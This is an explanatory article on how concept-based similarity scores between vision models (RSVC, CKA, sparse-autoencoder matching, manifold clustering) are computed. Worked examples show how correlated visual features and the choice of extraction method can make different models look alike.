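# How correlated visual features and concept extraction distort similarity scores between vision models

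## What it means to say that two vision models share a concept

A vision model is a neural network that takes an image and returns an output, such as the name of the bird in a photograph. The image passes through a series of layers, and each layer turns it into a list of numbers called activations, one for each of the layer's neurons. The way these activations encode a set of images is the layer's representation of that set.

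Two models can name the same birds correctly and still differ in what their layers encode. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2025) surveys methods for comparing models and mentions two uses for them. One is choosing models for an ensemble, where several models pool their answers and should not all make the same mistakes. The other is distillation, where a small model learns to imitate a large one.

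### Visual features, concepts and the factorization A ≈ UW

A visual feature is a property of an image, such as a bird's tail or a blue sky, and exists whether or not any model detects it. A concept is a component that an extraction method finds in a model's activations. The two are easy to confuse because analysts name concepts after features. For example, an analyst might name a concept "tail" because the images in which it is strongest all show a tail. But the concept may correspond to one feature, several, or none.

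*Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona, 2025) compares DINO and MAE, two networks pretrained on unlabelled images, after fine-tuning both on bird photographs. The two perform about equally well. The researchers found a concept in DINO's activations that is strongest on image patches showing a bluejay's tail. MAE's activations predicted that concept badly, which suggests that MAE does not encode the tail separately.

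Most extraction methods take a matrix of activations A, with one row per image and one column per neuron, and approximate it as the product of two smaller matrices, A ≈ UW. Suppose a layer has three neurons and an analyst shows the model four photographs: one showing a bird's tail, one showing its blue wing, one showing both and one showing neither.

$$
A=\begin{pmatrix}2&4&0\\0&1&3\\1&3&3\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}
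=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&1\\1&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}
\begin{pmatrix}1&2&0\\0&1&3\end{pmatrix}=UW
$$

The rows of W are the concept directions. The first, (1, 2, 0), is the pattern across the three neurons for the tail, and the second, (0, 1, 3), is the pattern for the blue wing. The middle neuron responds to both, so the two features can't be separated by looking at that neuron alone. The entries of U are the concept coefficients, the strength of each concept in each image. The third photograph has coefficients 1 and 1, so its activations are the sum of the two patterns, (1, 3, 3).

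The columns of U let us compare concepts across models, even if another model has a thousand neurons where this one has three and we have no way to match their neurons. The tail concept's column, (2, 0, 1, 0), has one entry per photograph, and so does any concept's column in any model that has processed the same photographs. If two columns are high for the same photographs and low for the same photographs, the two concepts respond to the same images.

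In this toy case, the product equals A exactly. With real activations, the product always differs from A by some reconstruction error, and none of the concepts capture what the model encodes in that error. Kondapaneni and colleagues note that the size of the error varies between models and may explain some of the patterns in their scores.

Non-negative matrix factorization is one way to find U and W, with the constraint that no entry of either matrix is negative. A typical algorithm starts from a guess, then alternates between adjusting U with W fixed and adjusting W with U fixed, reducing the squared difference between A and UW until the fit stops improving. Because nothing is negative, concepts can only add to one another and never cancel, which tends to produce components that look like parts of a scene. The constraint suits layers whose activations are never negative; for other layers,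 a variant constrains only U. The analyst must choose the number of concepts in advance. Kondapaneni and colleagues, whose coefficients are also non-negative, use ten for each class of object. More than one pair of matrices can fit the same activations about equally well, so the result can depend on the number of concepts and the starting guess.

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small network trained to produce a similar decomposition. Its encoder turns an activation vector into coefficients for a large dictionary of concepts and sets all but a few of them to zero. Its decoder multiplies the nonzero coefficients by their concept directions and sums the results, and training reduces the gap between this sum and the original activations. In the notation above, the decoder's weights are W and the encoder's outputs are U, but W now usually has far more rows than the layer has neurons, and each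 row of U is almost entirely zeros. *FaCT* (2025), a study of concept-based explanations for image classifiers, used dictionaries of 8,192 and 16,384 concepts with 8, 16 or 32 active at a time, which is at most 0.4 per cent of the dictionary. The trained encoder produces coefficients for a new image in a single pass. According to *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues, 2026), SAEs have become the default extraction method.

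### From one number to a score for each concept

Older methods compare two whole representations rather than individual concepts. One of them, representational similarity analysis (RSA), came from neuroscience, where a researcher may want to compare a brain region with a computer model but has no way to pair up their units. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili et al., 2014) describes RSA's central object as a matrix of distances between the response patterns that a set of stimuli elicits. To compare two vision models, the analyst computes the distance between the activation vectors for every pair of images within each model, which gives 499,500 distances per model for 1,000 images. The analyst then correlates the two lists of distances. A high correlation means that images close together in one model also tend to be close together in the other.

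Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, rests on the same idea. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, brought it to the comparison of neural networks. For two activation matrices A₁ and A₂, after subtracting from each column its mean, the linear version is

$$
\mathrm{CKA}(A_1,A_2)=\frac{\lVert A_2^{\mathsf T}A_1\rVert_F^2}{\lVert A_1^{\mathsf T}A_1\rVert_F\;\lVert A_2^{\mathsf T}A_2\rVert_F}
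$$

where the subscript F marks the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The numerator collects the squared dot products between every neuron of one model and every neuron of the other. Kornblith and colleagues point out that the same quantity comes out if one computes, within each model, the dot product between every pair of images and then multiplies the two resulting tables entry by entry and sums. The denominator keeps the score between 0 and 1. Rotating a representation, or multiplying all of it by one constant, leaves the score unchanged. Stretching it in one direction does change the score, and Kornblith and colleagues wanted this: a measure that ignores every invertible linear transformation, they prove, cannot tell apart any two full-rank representations with at least as many neurons as there are images.

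A single similarity score does not show which concepts two models share. Suppose four photographs cover every combination of tail and blue wing, present or absent, and the first model has one neuron for each feature. If the second model has only a tail neuron, the linear CKA between the two models is 1/√2, or about 0.71. If the second model has only a blue-wing neuron instead, the score is the same, even though the tail-only and wing-only models have no features in common. The score also depends on how strongly each neuron responds. If the first model's tail neuron responds three times as strongly, the score rises to 0.99 for the tail-only model and falls to 0.11 for the wing-only model, although the first model still encodes the same two features.

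The second effect also occurs in trained networks. In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) describe a small network that learned to classify two features of a string of binary digits, one easy (a linear function of the digits) and one hard (a highly nonlinear function). It classified both correctly on every held-out test case. Yet in the layer just before the output, the easy feature accounted for over 50 per cent of the variance and the hard one for about 5 per cent. Under RSA, this network scored as very similar to networks that had learned only the easy task and very different from networks that had learned only the hard one. They report similar imbalances in convolutional networks, a common kind of vision model.

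Klabunde and colleagues define 53 similarity measures in their survey and acknowledge that most are hard to interpret. Different measures can give substantially different results for the same pair of models. A score below the maximum also has no obvious meaning. For example, two vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.95 are 18 degrees apart, although the score suggests they are nearly identical.

These complaints pushed researchers towards concepts. Dhimoila and colleagues describe a move from coarse, single-score measures to analyses of individual features or concepts. Scoring each concept separately distinguishes the wing-only model from the tail-only model, because the first scores badly on the tail and the second on the wing. A single comparison using the method of Kondapaneni and colleagues can give the result that two models share a concept for the sky behind a bluejay but only one has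 a concept for the tail. Such a result invites a stronger interpretation than a CKA of 0.71 because it names specific concepts.

### Three claims behind a high score

When an analyst reports that one model's tail concept scores 0.9 against another model, readers may take the score as evidence for any of three claims.

- **The information claim:** the second model's activations carry the information, in the sense that one can predict from them how strong the tail concept is in an image.
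- **The component claim:** the second model has a component of its own for the tail.
- **The use claim:** both models use the tail in their decisions.

Each can be true while the next is false. Suppose the first model has a tail concept and relies on it to recognize bluejays. The test set consists of bluejay photographs that usually show both the tail and the blue wing or neither. Three candidates for the second model then differ as follows.

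| What the second model does | Information claim | Component claim | Use claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encodes the blue wing, not the tail | True for photographs like these | False | False |
| Encodes both separately, but decides by the wing alone | True | True | False |
| Encodes both separately and decides by both | True | True | True |

The wing-only model passes the first test because, in these photographs, an active wing neuron is good evidence of a tail. Photographs of a bluejay whose tail is hidden behind a branch would reveal that this model relies on the wing, but they would not identify the model that encodes the tail without using it. To identify that model, one would have to intervene, for example by erasing the tail from the picture, or by setting the tail coefficient to zero and passing the altered activations to the rest of the network, and then check whether the answer changes.

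The information claim is empty unless it limits how the prediction works. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) note in *Use and usability* that the retina's signals contain enough information to identify the object in view, but that only a complicated nonlinear decoder could extract the answer directly from them. By the same reasoning, the raw pixels of a photograph carry every visual feature in it. Researchers therefore usually allow only a linear prediction, a weighted sum of activations, on the assumption that later layers can also recover whatever a weighted sum can.

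Dhimoila and colleagues draw a distinction close to the one between information and component. Translation means that one model's representation can be rebuilt from the other's concepts, while concept consistency means that the concepts themselves match one to one. In theory, the two occur together if each model's concepts reconstruct its activations and no two sets of coefficients produce the same activations. An SAE violates the second condition because its dictionary has more concepts than the model has neurons, so different combinations of concepts can add up to the same vector. Sparsity rules out most of these combinations, but it did not solve the problem in the experiments, where methods that did well on translation did not reliably achieve consistency, nor the reverse. Good prediction from one model to another is therefore weak evidence that their concepts correspond.

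Earlier work, mostly in neuroscience, distinguishes having a component from using it. In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) argue against what they call the "decoder's dictum", the inference that if information can be decoded from neural activity, the activity represents that information. Baker and colleagues sort research on representation into three levels, according to whether internal states carry information, carry it in a usable form, or play a causal part in what the system does. They place linear decoding and RSA on the middle level. Neither method can show that a system uses what it encodes. For the third level they call for interventions, such as an experiment in which altering activity in a motion-sensitive area of a monkey's brain changed the animal's judgements of motion.

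Kondapaneni and colleagues replaced each concept's real coefficients with predicted ones, one concept at a time, and observed the effect on the classifier's output. For concepts that mattered little to the model's decisions, even badly wrong coefficients made no difference. Such a concept is still a component of the activations, so two models could share it perfectly even if it had no effect on how either classifies images.

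Whether a model uses a concept also depends on the task. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses a criterion that Harding proposed in 2023, under which a system must use the information in its activations to perform a particular task. The paper objects that tying representation to a task makes statements about it less general. For comparing vision models, the restriction seems worth the loss of generality. A tail may help to separate two species of jay but not birds from cars, so saying that both models use it means little without naming the decision it is used for.

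Agreement between the models' answers does not establish the use claim either. Klabunde and colleagues observe that two models with similar outputs may have dissimilar representations, and that models may agree on one set of images only because those images were easy. A low similarity score does not disprove the use claim. Lampinen and colleagues describe a network that classified by the hard feature without error, even though RSA barely detected that feature.

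### When a proxy counts as an error

A confound is any factor, other than shared encoding of a feature, that systematically raises or lowers a similarity score. Whether it is a problem depends on the claim the score is meant to support.

The blue wing in the example is a proxy for the tail, meaning a different feature that predicts the tail concept only because the two occur together in the images used. Suppose an engineer replaces the first model with the second but still has a filing system that runs on the old tail coefficients. If the new photographs come from the same source as the old ones, the engineer can predict the coefficients from the wing and the system will keep working. The information claim is therefore true for images like those in the test. But a biologist would be wrong to take the same score as evidence that the second model has a component for tails, or to conclude that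 both models use the tail to decide. The engineer's predictions would also fail if the photographs changed, say to a species with a blue wing and a short tail.

Baker and colleagues require, even at their lowest level, that the dependence between an internal state and the thing it represents not be spurious. A correlation that holds only for photographs from one source arguably fails that condition. The engineer's looser standard is good enough for prediction, as long as whoever reports the score also states which images it holds for.

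The two most important confounds in concept scores are correlated visual features and the extraction method. When two features often occur together in the test images, a model that encodes only one of them can appear to share another model's concept of the other. The extraction method can merge features that a model represents separately, or split a single feature into several, so the score depends on the method as well as the models.

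## Computing a concept similarity score

Kondapaneni and colleagues call their method RSVC, from the initials of their paper's title. It takes two trained models and a collection of photographs, and scores how well one model reproduces each concept of the other. The two models can have different architectures. The experiments cover ResNet convolutional networks and vision transformers (ViTs), which cut an image into small squares and process them as a sequence.

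### From photographs to comparable coefficients

RSVC handles one object class at a time. For the class "bluejay", the analyst collects photographs that the first model classified as bluejays (100 in the published experiments), then does the same for the second model. Selecting photographs by the model's prediction instead of the correct label includes its mistakes, such as a kingfisher classified as a bluejay, and therefore the concepts behind them. Because RSVC works class by class, each concept is tied to one class. A model might have one tail concept for bluejays and another for magpies, and RSVC doesn't check whether they are the same.

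A photograph of a bluejay usually contains a tail, a wing and some background, so the analyst next cuts it into patches, which are more likely to show a single visual feature. The analyst resizes each photograph to 224 by 224 pixels, takes 16 evenly spaced patches of 64 by 64 pixels, and enlarges each patch to the model's full input size. Each patch covers only 8 per cent of the picture, so this step assumes that the features of interest are small. A bird's posture, or its size relative to the branch it sits on, will rarely fit in one patch. The step also assumes that a model responds to a patch magnified 3.5 times much as it would to an ordinary photograph. Kondapaneni and colleagues argue that this second assumption is reasonable because all their models were trained on random crops.

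The analyst then runs the patches through the model and records the activations of one layer. A ResNet layer produces a value for each neuron at each position in the image, and RSVC averages these values over the positions. For a ViT, RSVC uses the class token, a vector that combines information from the whole image. With 100 photographs, the matrix A has 1,600 rows.

Factorizing A into ten concepts gives U and W. Kondapaneni and colleagues use non-negative matrix factorization for ResNets and semi-non-negative factorization, which requires only U to be non-negative, for ViTs. Two ViT concepts can therefore cancel each other in some neurons even when both are present in a patch, and there is less reason to expect each to look like a separate part of the scene. Ten concepts is a compromise between reconstruction error and computing time. Using the same number for every class and model assumes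 that a class with varied photographs needs no more concepts than a class with uniform ones.

At this point the two models' coefficients are not yet comparable, because the models put different photographs into the class. RSVC therefore pools the two sets of photographs, runs all the patches through both models, and recomputes each model's coefficients on the pooled set while keeping its concept directions fixed:

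$$
\min_{U_1\ge 0}\ \lVert A_1-U_1W_1\rVert^2
$$

In the earlier example, the tail's direction was (1, 2, 0) and the blue wing's was (0, 1, 3). If a new photograph produces the activations (0, 0, 3), ordinary least squares gives the wing a coefficient of 0.98 and the tail −0.39. When coefficients can't be negative, the best fit is 0.9 for the wing and 0 for the tail. This reproduces the activations as (0, 0.9, 2.7), which is close but not exact because something in the photograph activated the third neuron without the second, and neither concept describes it.

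Fixing the directions assumes that concepts found in one model's photographs also suit the other's. If only the second model classifies pictures of bird feeders as bluejays, the first model's photographs won't include those pictures. Feeders then can't be extracted as a concept of the first model, even if its activations encode them well.

### The matching score

Each concept has a column of coefficients, one per patch, and the patches are the same for both models. The simpler of RSVC's two scores is the Pearson correlation between these columns, which is 1 when one column is an increasing linear function of the other and 0 when they have no linear relationship. A column's scale and average level don't affect the score. For example, the columns (2, 0, 1, 0) and (4, 1, 2, 1) have a correlation of 0.98.

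Write R for the table of correlations between each concept i of the first model and each concept j of the second. The matching score of a concept is the largest entry in its row or column:

$$
R_{ij}=\operatorname{corr}(u_1^i,u_2^j),\qquad
m_1^i=\max_j R_{ij},\qquad
m_2^j=\max_i R_{ij}
$$

Here u₁ⁱ is the column of U₁ for concept i. The paper's formula swaps the subscripts of the two maxima relative to its text, which matters to anyone reporting the two directions separately. To get one number for a pair of layers, RSVC averages the matching scores over concepts and classes in each direction, then averages the two directions.

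Suppose each model has two concepts, with these correlations.

| | Model 2, concept 1 | Model 2, concept 2 | Row maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1, concept 1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Model 1, concept 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Column maximum | 0.9 | 0.4 | |

The row maxima average 0.70 and the column maxima 0.65, so the overall score is 0.675. Both row maxima lie in the first column, so both concepts of model 1 have the same best match in model 2, and model 2's other concept is not the best match for either. One-to-one matching requires each concept to have a different partner, which leaves two possible pairings. Pairing like-numbered concepts gives an average of (0.9 + 0.4)/2 = 0.65, and the other pairing gives (0.3 + 0.5)/2 = 0.40. The one-to-one score is the higher average, 0.65. This score cannot exceed the average of the row maxima or that of the column maxima, because each selected entry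 is at most the maximum of its row and of its column.

The choice between the two kinds of matching predates concept extraction. *Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015) applied both to individual neurons in four convolutional networks that differed only in their random starting weights. The two procedures chose the same partner for most neurons, especially those with high correlations. Where they disagreed, the one-to-one partner was often a much worse match. Li and colleagues suggested that one network might use six neurons to cover variation among human faces where another uses five. One-to-one matching then leaves the sixth neuron with an almost unrelated partner, although both networks encode faces equally well. Allowing shared partners avoids this penalty for a harmless difference in the number of neurons or concepts, but it can hide a concept that one network lacks.

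A later variant, soft matching, lets a unit divide itself among several partners. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, define it as

$$
\max_{P\ge 0}\sum_{i,j}P_{ij}R_{ij},\qquad
\sum_jP_{ij}=\frac1{N_1},\qquad
\sum_iP_{ij}=\frac1{N_2}
$$

where N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of units. If the six face neurons and the five were the only units in their networks, each of the six would have a weight of 1/6 to distribute and each of the five would receive 1/5, so none of the six would have to pair with something unrelated. When both networks have the same number of units, soft matching gives the same score as one-to-one matching. That is always the case for RSVC, with ten concepts on each side.

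Taking a maximum also inflates the score a little by chance. RSVC computes its correlations from 50 photographs per class, or 800 patches. If the patches were independent, correlations between unrelated columns would scatter around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.035, and the largest of ten would average about 0.05. Patches from the same photograph resemble each other, so the real figure is probably higher. The effect grows with the number of candidates, and the largest of 8,192 such correlations would average about 0.13. Longon and colleagues avoid the problem by choosing each unit's partner using one part of the data and computing the correlation on the rest.

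### The regression score

A low matching score may only mean that the extraction method divided up the second model's activations differently. RSVC's other score removes one of the two extractions. It takes a concept's coefficients in the first model as the target and predicts them from all of the second model's neurons, without using the second model's concepts at all:

$$
w^*=\arg\min_w\ \frac1n\lVert A_2w-u_1\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert w\rVert_1,
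\qquad
\text{score}=\operatorname{corr}(A_2w^*,\,u_1)
$$

Here n is the number of patches and ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. This kind of regression, called the lasso, penalizes the size of the weights and so sets many of them to exactly zero. The strength of the penalty, λ, is 0.1. RSVC uses the penalty because the last layer of a ResNet-50 has 2,048 neurons, while the regressions are trained on only 80 to 3,200 patches. Without it, a regression with so many weights could fit the training patches perfectly and fail on new ones.

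RSVC first rescales inputs and targets to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If a single neuron correlates with the target at 0.8 and the lasso penalty λ is 0.1, the neuron gets a weight of 0.8 − λ/2 = 0.75. This shrinks the predictions slightly, but correlation ignores scale, so the score is still 0.8. A neuron that correlates at less than 0.05 gets a weight of zero. With many neurons, the penalty can lower the score by removing weak but useful ones, and Kondapaneni and colleagues found that similarity fell as they raised λ. Anyone reproducing the score should check how their software defines the penalty, because common lasso packages, including scikit-learn, halve the squared-error term, which doubles the cut-off to 0.1 for the same λ. If every weight is zero, the prediction is constant and its correlation is undefined, so the analyst also needs a rule for that case.

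For each concept, the analyst trains five regressions on different portions of the training images, averages their weights, and tests the averaged regression on images from the dataset's validation or test split. The score therefore measures prediction on images that were not used to train the regression or, usually, the models. The matching score uses images from the models' training set, so the difference in images may partly explain a gap between the two scores.

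RSVC also computes a baseline by predicting each concept from its own model's activations. The baseline may be below 1 because concept coefficients can't be negative, which makes them a nonlinear function of the activations that a weighted sum can't reproduce exactly. The baselines were well above the cross-model scores, although in some ViTs even important concepts were hard to predict from the model's own neurons. A cross-model score of 0.6 suggests a real difference between the models if the baseline is 0.95, but a much smaller one if the baseline is 0.65.

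The regression score is evidence for the information claim but not for the component claim, because the regression can use any combination of neurons. The matching score comes closer to supporting the component claim because it requires a single extracted concept in the other model, but it depends on two extractions instead of one. Kondapaneni and colleagues regard the matching score as a noisy lower bound on similarity and use it where speed matters.

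### Similarity and importance in four pairs of models

Kondapaneni and colleagues compared four pairs of models. Two pairs each contain a smaller and a larger network from the same family (ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, ViT-S and ViT-L). On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the larger network is more accurate by nine percentage points for the ResNets and four and a half for the ViTs. In the other two pairs (ResNet-50 and ViT-S, DINO and MAE), the models perform about equally well.

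To find out which differences matter, they also measured how much each concept affects its own model's decisions, using integrated gradients. This technique scales a patch's coefficients up from zero to their actual values in 30 steps, records at each step how fast the class output changes with each coefficient, and multiplies the average rate by the coefficient. For example, if the class output always rises by 3 for each unit of the tail concept, and a patch has a tail coefficient of 2, the tail contributes 6.

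Most concepts had regression scores above 0.6 in all four comparisons. The ResNets had a longer tail of low-scoring concepts that hardly affected any decision. Every pair except DINO and MAE also had several concepts with low or medium similarity and medium or high importance. Kondapaneni and colleagues conclude that the differences between models come mainly from many concepts of medium similarity and importance, plus a few that are important to one model and nearly absent from the other. DINO and MAE averaged 0.80 in both directions, even though MAE predicted DINO's bluejay-tail concept badly.

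The matching score takes little enough compute to calculate for every pair of layers. It was highest in the early layers, declined with depth and rose slightly towards the end. Similar layers were sometimes at different depths in the two models. The first 26 of the selected ResNet-50 layers were most similar to the first four of ViT-S, and a run of middle layers in ViT-S resembled a much longer run of middle layers in ViT-L.

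A low score does not show what the second model lacks. People usually interpret a concept by looking at the patches where it is strongest, but Kondapaneni and colleagues warn that this can mislead. Squared error penalizes mistakes on the largest coefficients most, so the predicted concept may have the same top patches as the real one but be unrelated to it elsewhere. They instead look at the patches where the prediction is much too high or much too low, after excluding the ten strongest patches and allowing only one patch per photograph.

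In the strawberry class, ViT-S has a concept that responds to mixed fruit including strawberries. It is one of the least similar concepts with a noticeable effect on decisions. A regression from ResNet-50's neurons could not reproduce it, and the patches for which it predicted too strong a response showed only strawberries. In the grey whale class, ViT-L has a concept for whales lying level with the surface, and the prediction from ViT-S was too high for whales leaping out of the water. The researchers chose and named these examples by eye. ChatGPT-4o described the collages similarly, but agreement on what the patches show does not establish why the regression failed. The researchers' barbell and volleyball examples have the same problem.

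Comparing ResNet-18 with ResNet-50 on all 1,000 ImageNet classes took about 20 hours on a single consumer graphics card. Measuring importance took more than half of that time, and the regressions on the last layer took two and a half hours. Kondapaneni and colleagues have published code for this comparison and for a controlled experiment with an artificial pink square. The repository lists the remaining comparisons as not yet added.

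### Concepts as clusters instead of directions

RSVC treats a concept as a direction in the space of activations, so twice as much tail means moving twice as far along the same line. *Beyond Scalars* (Vielhaben, Bareeva et al., 2025) drops this assumption and defines a concept as a manifold, a possibly curved surface along which similar activations lie. UMAP, an algorithm designed to keep near neighbours together, compresses the activations, and HDBSCAN then finds dense clusters in the result. HDBSCAN does not need the number of clusters in advance and can leave isolated points unassigned. Each activation vector then gets a score for its proximity to each cluster.

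Clusters have no coefficients that add up to the activations, so the comparison starts instead from the Rand index, which measures agreement between two ways of grouping the same items. Suppose one model groups four photographs as {1, 2} and {3, 4}, and another as {1, 2, 3} and {4}. Of the six pairs of photographs, both models put 1 and 2 together and both keep 4 apart from 1 and from 2. They disagree about the other three pairs, so the index is 3/6, or 0.5. Vielhaben and colleagues use a generalized version that replaces "together or apart" with degrees of proximity. They then break the total down into distances between individual concepts, and pair the concepts one to one with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the best overall assignment without trying them all.

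The method resembles RSA because it compares pairs of images within each model, but it can show which groups of images account for the agreement. In a sanity check, the manifold definition worked better for this purpose than linear alternatives. Its flexibility has a drawback when features combine. Unlike a factorization, a clustering method cannot describe a photograph of a tail and a blue wing as the sum of two concepts. Many such photographs might well form a third cluster, "tail and wing", and a model that encodes two features would appear to have three concepts.

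Vielhaben and colleagues applied the method to four ViTs trained in different ways and found that the models trained with more supervision had less semantically organized representations. This finding is worth following up, but it doesn't yet establish a general rule about supervision, because it rests on only four models and their training procedures can differ in several respects at once.

### Matching sparse autoencoder concepts across 21 encoders

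RSVC's ten concepts per class are few enough to examine by hand. *Explaining How Visual, Textual and Multimodal Encoders Share Concepts* (Cornet, Besançon and Le Borgne, 2025) works at a much larger scale, comparing 21 encoders, the parts of models that turn an input into activations. Some encoders process only images and some only text. Others come in pairs, one for images and one for text, trained so that a photograph and its caption produce similar outputs. CLIP is the best-known model with paired encoders.

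For each encoder, they trained SAEs with eight times as many concepts as the layer has neurons, which gives a large encoder 8,192 concepts per layer. They kept only the 32 highest coefficients for each input during training, but used the coefficients from before this cut for the comparison. The main dataset was COCO, with 118,287 captioned photographs. Image encoders process the photographs and text encoders process the captions, so every concept in every encoder has one coefficient per photograph–caption pair, and the matching score can be used unchanged.

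Cornet and colleagues replace the plain average of the matching scores with a weighted one:

$$
\mathrm{wMPPC}_{1\to2}=\frac{\sum_i S_i\,m_1^i}{\sum_i S_i},
\qquad S_i=\sum_x f_i(x)
$$

where fᵢ(x) is the coefficient of concept i for input x. (The initials stand for weighted maximum pairwise Pearson correlation.) Concepts that are frequent and strong count for more. In the two-by-two example above, if concept 1 of the first model had three times the total of concept 2, its score towards the second model would rise from 0.70 to (3 × 0.9 + 0.5)/4 = 0.80. In real encoders, too, the weighting tends to raise the result: between CLIP and a similar model, SigLIP2, a concept's weight correlated at 0.36 with its matching score. Anyone implementing the formula should also note that coefficients taken before the cut can be negative, so nothing in the formula prevents a negative weight.

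Averaged over pairs of large image encoders on COCO, the score was 0.463 with all layers and 0.265 with only the last. From image encoders to text encoders, it was about the same, at 0.204 with all layers and 0.213 with only the last. Cornet and colleagues infer that most of what image and text encoders share is in their last layers. The all-layer scores call for caution because, for any given concept, a larger pool of candidates can raise the maximum but cannot lower it.

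These scores are on a different scale from RSVC's, so they can't be compared directly with its 0.6 and above. When Cornet and colleagues trained two SAEs on the same CLIP image encoder, the score between them was 0.585. Since even a model compared with itself scores well below 1, 0.265 should be judged against 0.585. They also established a floor by shuffling the coefficients across images, which reduced the score from 0.585 to 0.0125. This rules out chance as an explanation for the higher score, but it doesn't rule out visual features that occur together, because shuffling also destroys the correlations those features produce.

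The score also varies with the photographs used. When only last layers were compared, the average score between image encoders was 0.377 on a dataset of flowers, 0.265 on COCO and 0.187 on pictures collected from the web. The researchers trained new SAEs for each dataset, so the effect of the test images can't be separated from the effect of the changed concepts.

The score also depends on the direction of comparison. The last-layer score was 0.128 from CLIP's image encoder to SigLIP2's text encoder and 0.054 in the opposite direction. Cornet and colleagues interpret such gaps as a sign that SigLIP2's text encoder has many concepts that image encoders lack. They advise against averaging the two directions because that would hide the difference, but RSVC's overall matching score does average them.

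To find individual concepts that one group of models shares and another lacks, they introduced a further score, Comparative Sharedness. For a concept i with weight Sᵢ, it is

$$
S_i\left[\Big(\min_{g\in G}\rho_{i,g}\Big)^2-\Big(\max_{h\in H}\rho_{i,h}\Big)^2\right]
$$

where ρ is the concept's matching score against a model in group G or group H. A concept with a weight of 1 that scores at least 0.8 against every model in G and at most 0.3 against any in H gets 0.64 − 0.09 = 0.55. Taking CLIP's image concepts as the starting point, Cornet and colleagues put other caption-trained image encoders in G, together with a second SAE of CLIP itself, and three encoders trained without captions in H. They then examined the top 1 per cent, 81 concepts out of 8,192.

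Many of these concepts group pictures that look different but are related in meaning. One responds to elephants, zebras and giraffes, and another to several kinds of Italian food. Concepts for zebras alone or pizza alone did not rank highly. Another responds to horses, skis, bicycles and jet skis, all things that people ride. Cornet and colleagues attribute such concepts to training on text. To test this, they repeated the search with two text-only encoders in G, which processed the captions of the same photographs. The top 81 concepts fell into much the same categories, and 16 of them were on both lists.

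Two random selections of 81 concepts from 8,192 would share fewer than one on average, so an overlap of 16 is far above chance. But both searches used the same concept weights and excluded the same three encoders, and either of these would produce some overlap even if text had no influence. The caption-trained encoders also learned from different photographs than the encoders in H. Training the same architecture on the same photographs, with and without captions, would separate the effect of text from that of the images.

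## When correlated visual features make different models look alike

Suppose one model detects only a bluejay's tail and another detects only its blue wing. They encode different features, so a measure of shared encoding should return zero. An analyst compares the models on 100 photographs. In 45, the bird is side-on and both features are visible. Neither feature is visible in another 45, five show only the tail, and five show only the wing.

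Give each model one concept, with a coefficient of 1 when its feature is visible and 0 when it isn't. Each feature is visible in half the photographs, so the correlation between the two columns is

$$
r=\frac{P(\text{both})-P(\text{tail})\,P(\text{wing})}{\sqrt{P(\text{tail})\,(1-P(\text{tail}))\,P(\text{wing})\,(1-P(\text{wing}))}}=\frac{0.45-0.25}{0.25}=0.8
$$

and the matching score is 0.8. The same holds for any two models that each detect one feature perfectly: their matching score is the correlation r between the features. Linear CKA gives the square of it. With one column per model, x and y, each with its mean subtracted, the matrix norms in the formula reduce to sums of products:

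$$
\mathrm{CKA}(x,y)=\frac{(x^{\mathsf T}y)^2}{(x^{\mathsf T}x)(y^{\mathsf T}y)}=r^2=0.64
$$

CKA would also give 0.64 to two models that both detect the tail if their coefficients correlated at 0.8, so the lower number doesn't show that CKA is less likely to mistake different features for the same one.

Real detectors make mistakes, which lowers every score, whether or not the models detect the same feature. Suppose the first model's coefficients correlate at 0.9 with the presence of a tail, and the second model's at 0.9 with the presence of a wing. If their errors are independent and tails and wings correlate at 0.8, the matching score is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.65. Two models that both detect the tail this well would get 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. But two perfect detectors of different features would also get 0.81 if the features correlated at 0.81, and we couldn't tell these cases apart from the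 two columns of coefficients.

Negative correlations also affect some similarity measures. The matching score takes the largest signed correlation, so a feature that tends to be absent when the target is present adds nothing. CKA counts such a feature because it squares the correlation, and a regression can use it by giving it a negative weight. For example, a neuron for round traffic signs can help a regression predict a concept for triangular ones.

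### Several weak proxies in one regression

The regression score can be further off than the matching score, because a regression can add proxies together. Take the tail concept of model 1 as the target, and suppose that model 2 has k neurons for other things that tend to appear with a tail, such as the wing, the crest or the black collar. Rescale all of them to mean 0 and variance 1. Each neuron correlates c with the target and p with each of the other neurons. Since the neurons are interchangeable, the best prediction weights them equally, and it is enough to look at their plain sum. The covariance of this sum with the target is kc, and its variance is k + k(k − 1)p. The squared correlation is therefore

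$$
R^2=\frac{(kc)^2}{k+k(k-1)p}=\frac{k\,c^2}{1+(k-1)\,p}
$$

Model 2 has no detector for the tail. With k = 5, c = 0.5 and p = 0.2, R² is still 1.25/1.8, or 0.69, and the regression score is its square root, 0.83. The best single match is only 0.50.

The less the proxies overlap with one another, the more each one adds. This table gives the regression score for c = 0.5.

| Number of proxies | p = 0.2 | p = 0.25 | p = 0.5 |
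|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.67 |

The middle column is perhaps the most natural case. If the proxies occur together only because each accompanies the tail, then p equals c², which is 0.25 here. Just five such proxies give a score that most readers would take as good evidence of a shared concept.

The lasso penalty in RSVC doesn't prevent this. With λ = 0.1, each of the five neurons gets a weight of 0.25 instead of the 0.28 it would get without the penalty. Because all five weights shrink equally, the penalty only rescales the prediction, and the score remains 0.83. The same-model baseline doesn't reveal the problem either, because it doesn't involve model 2.

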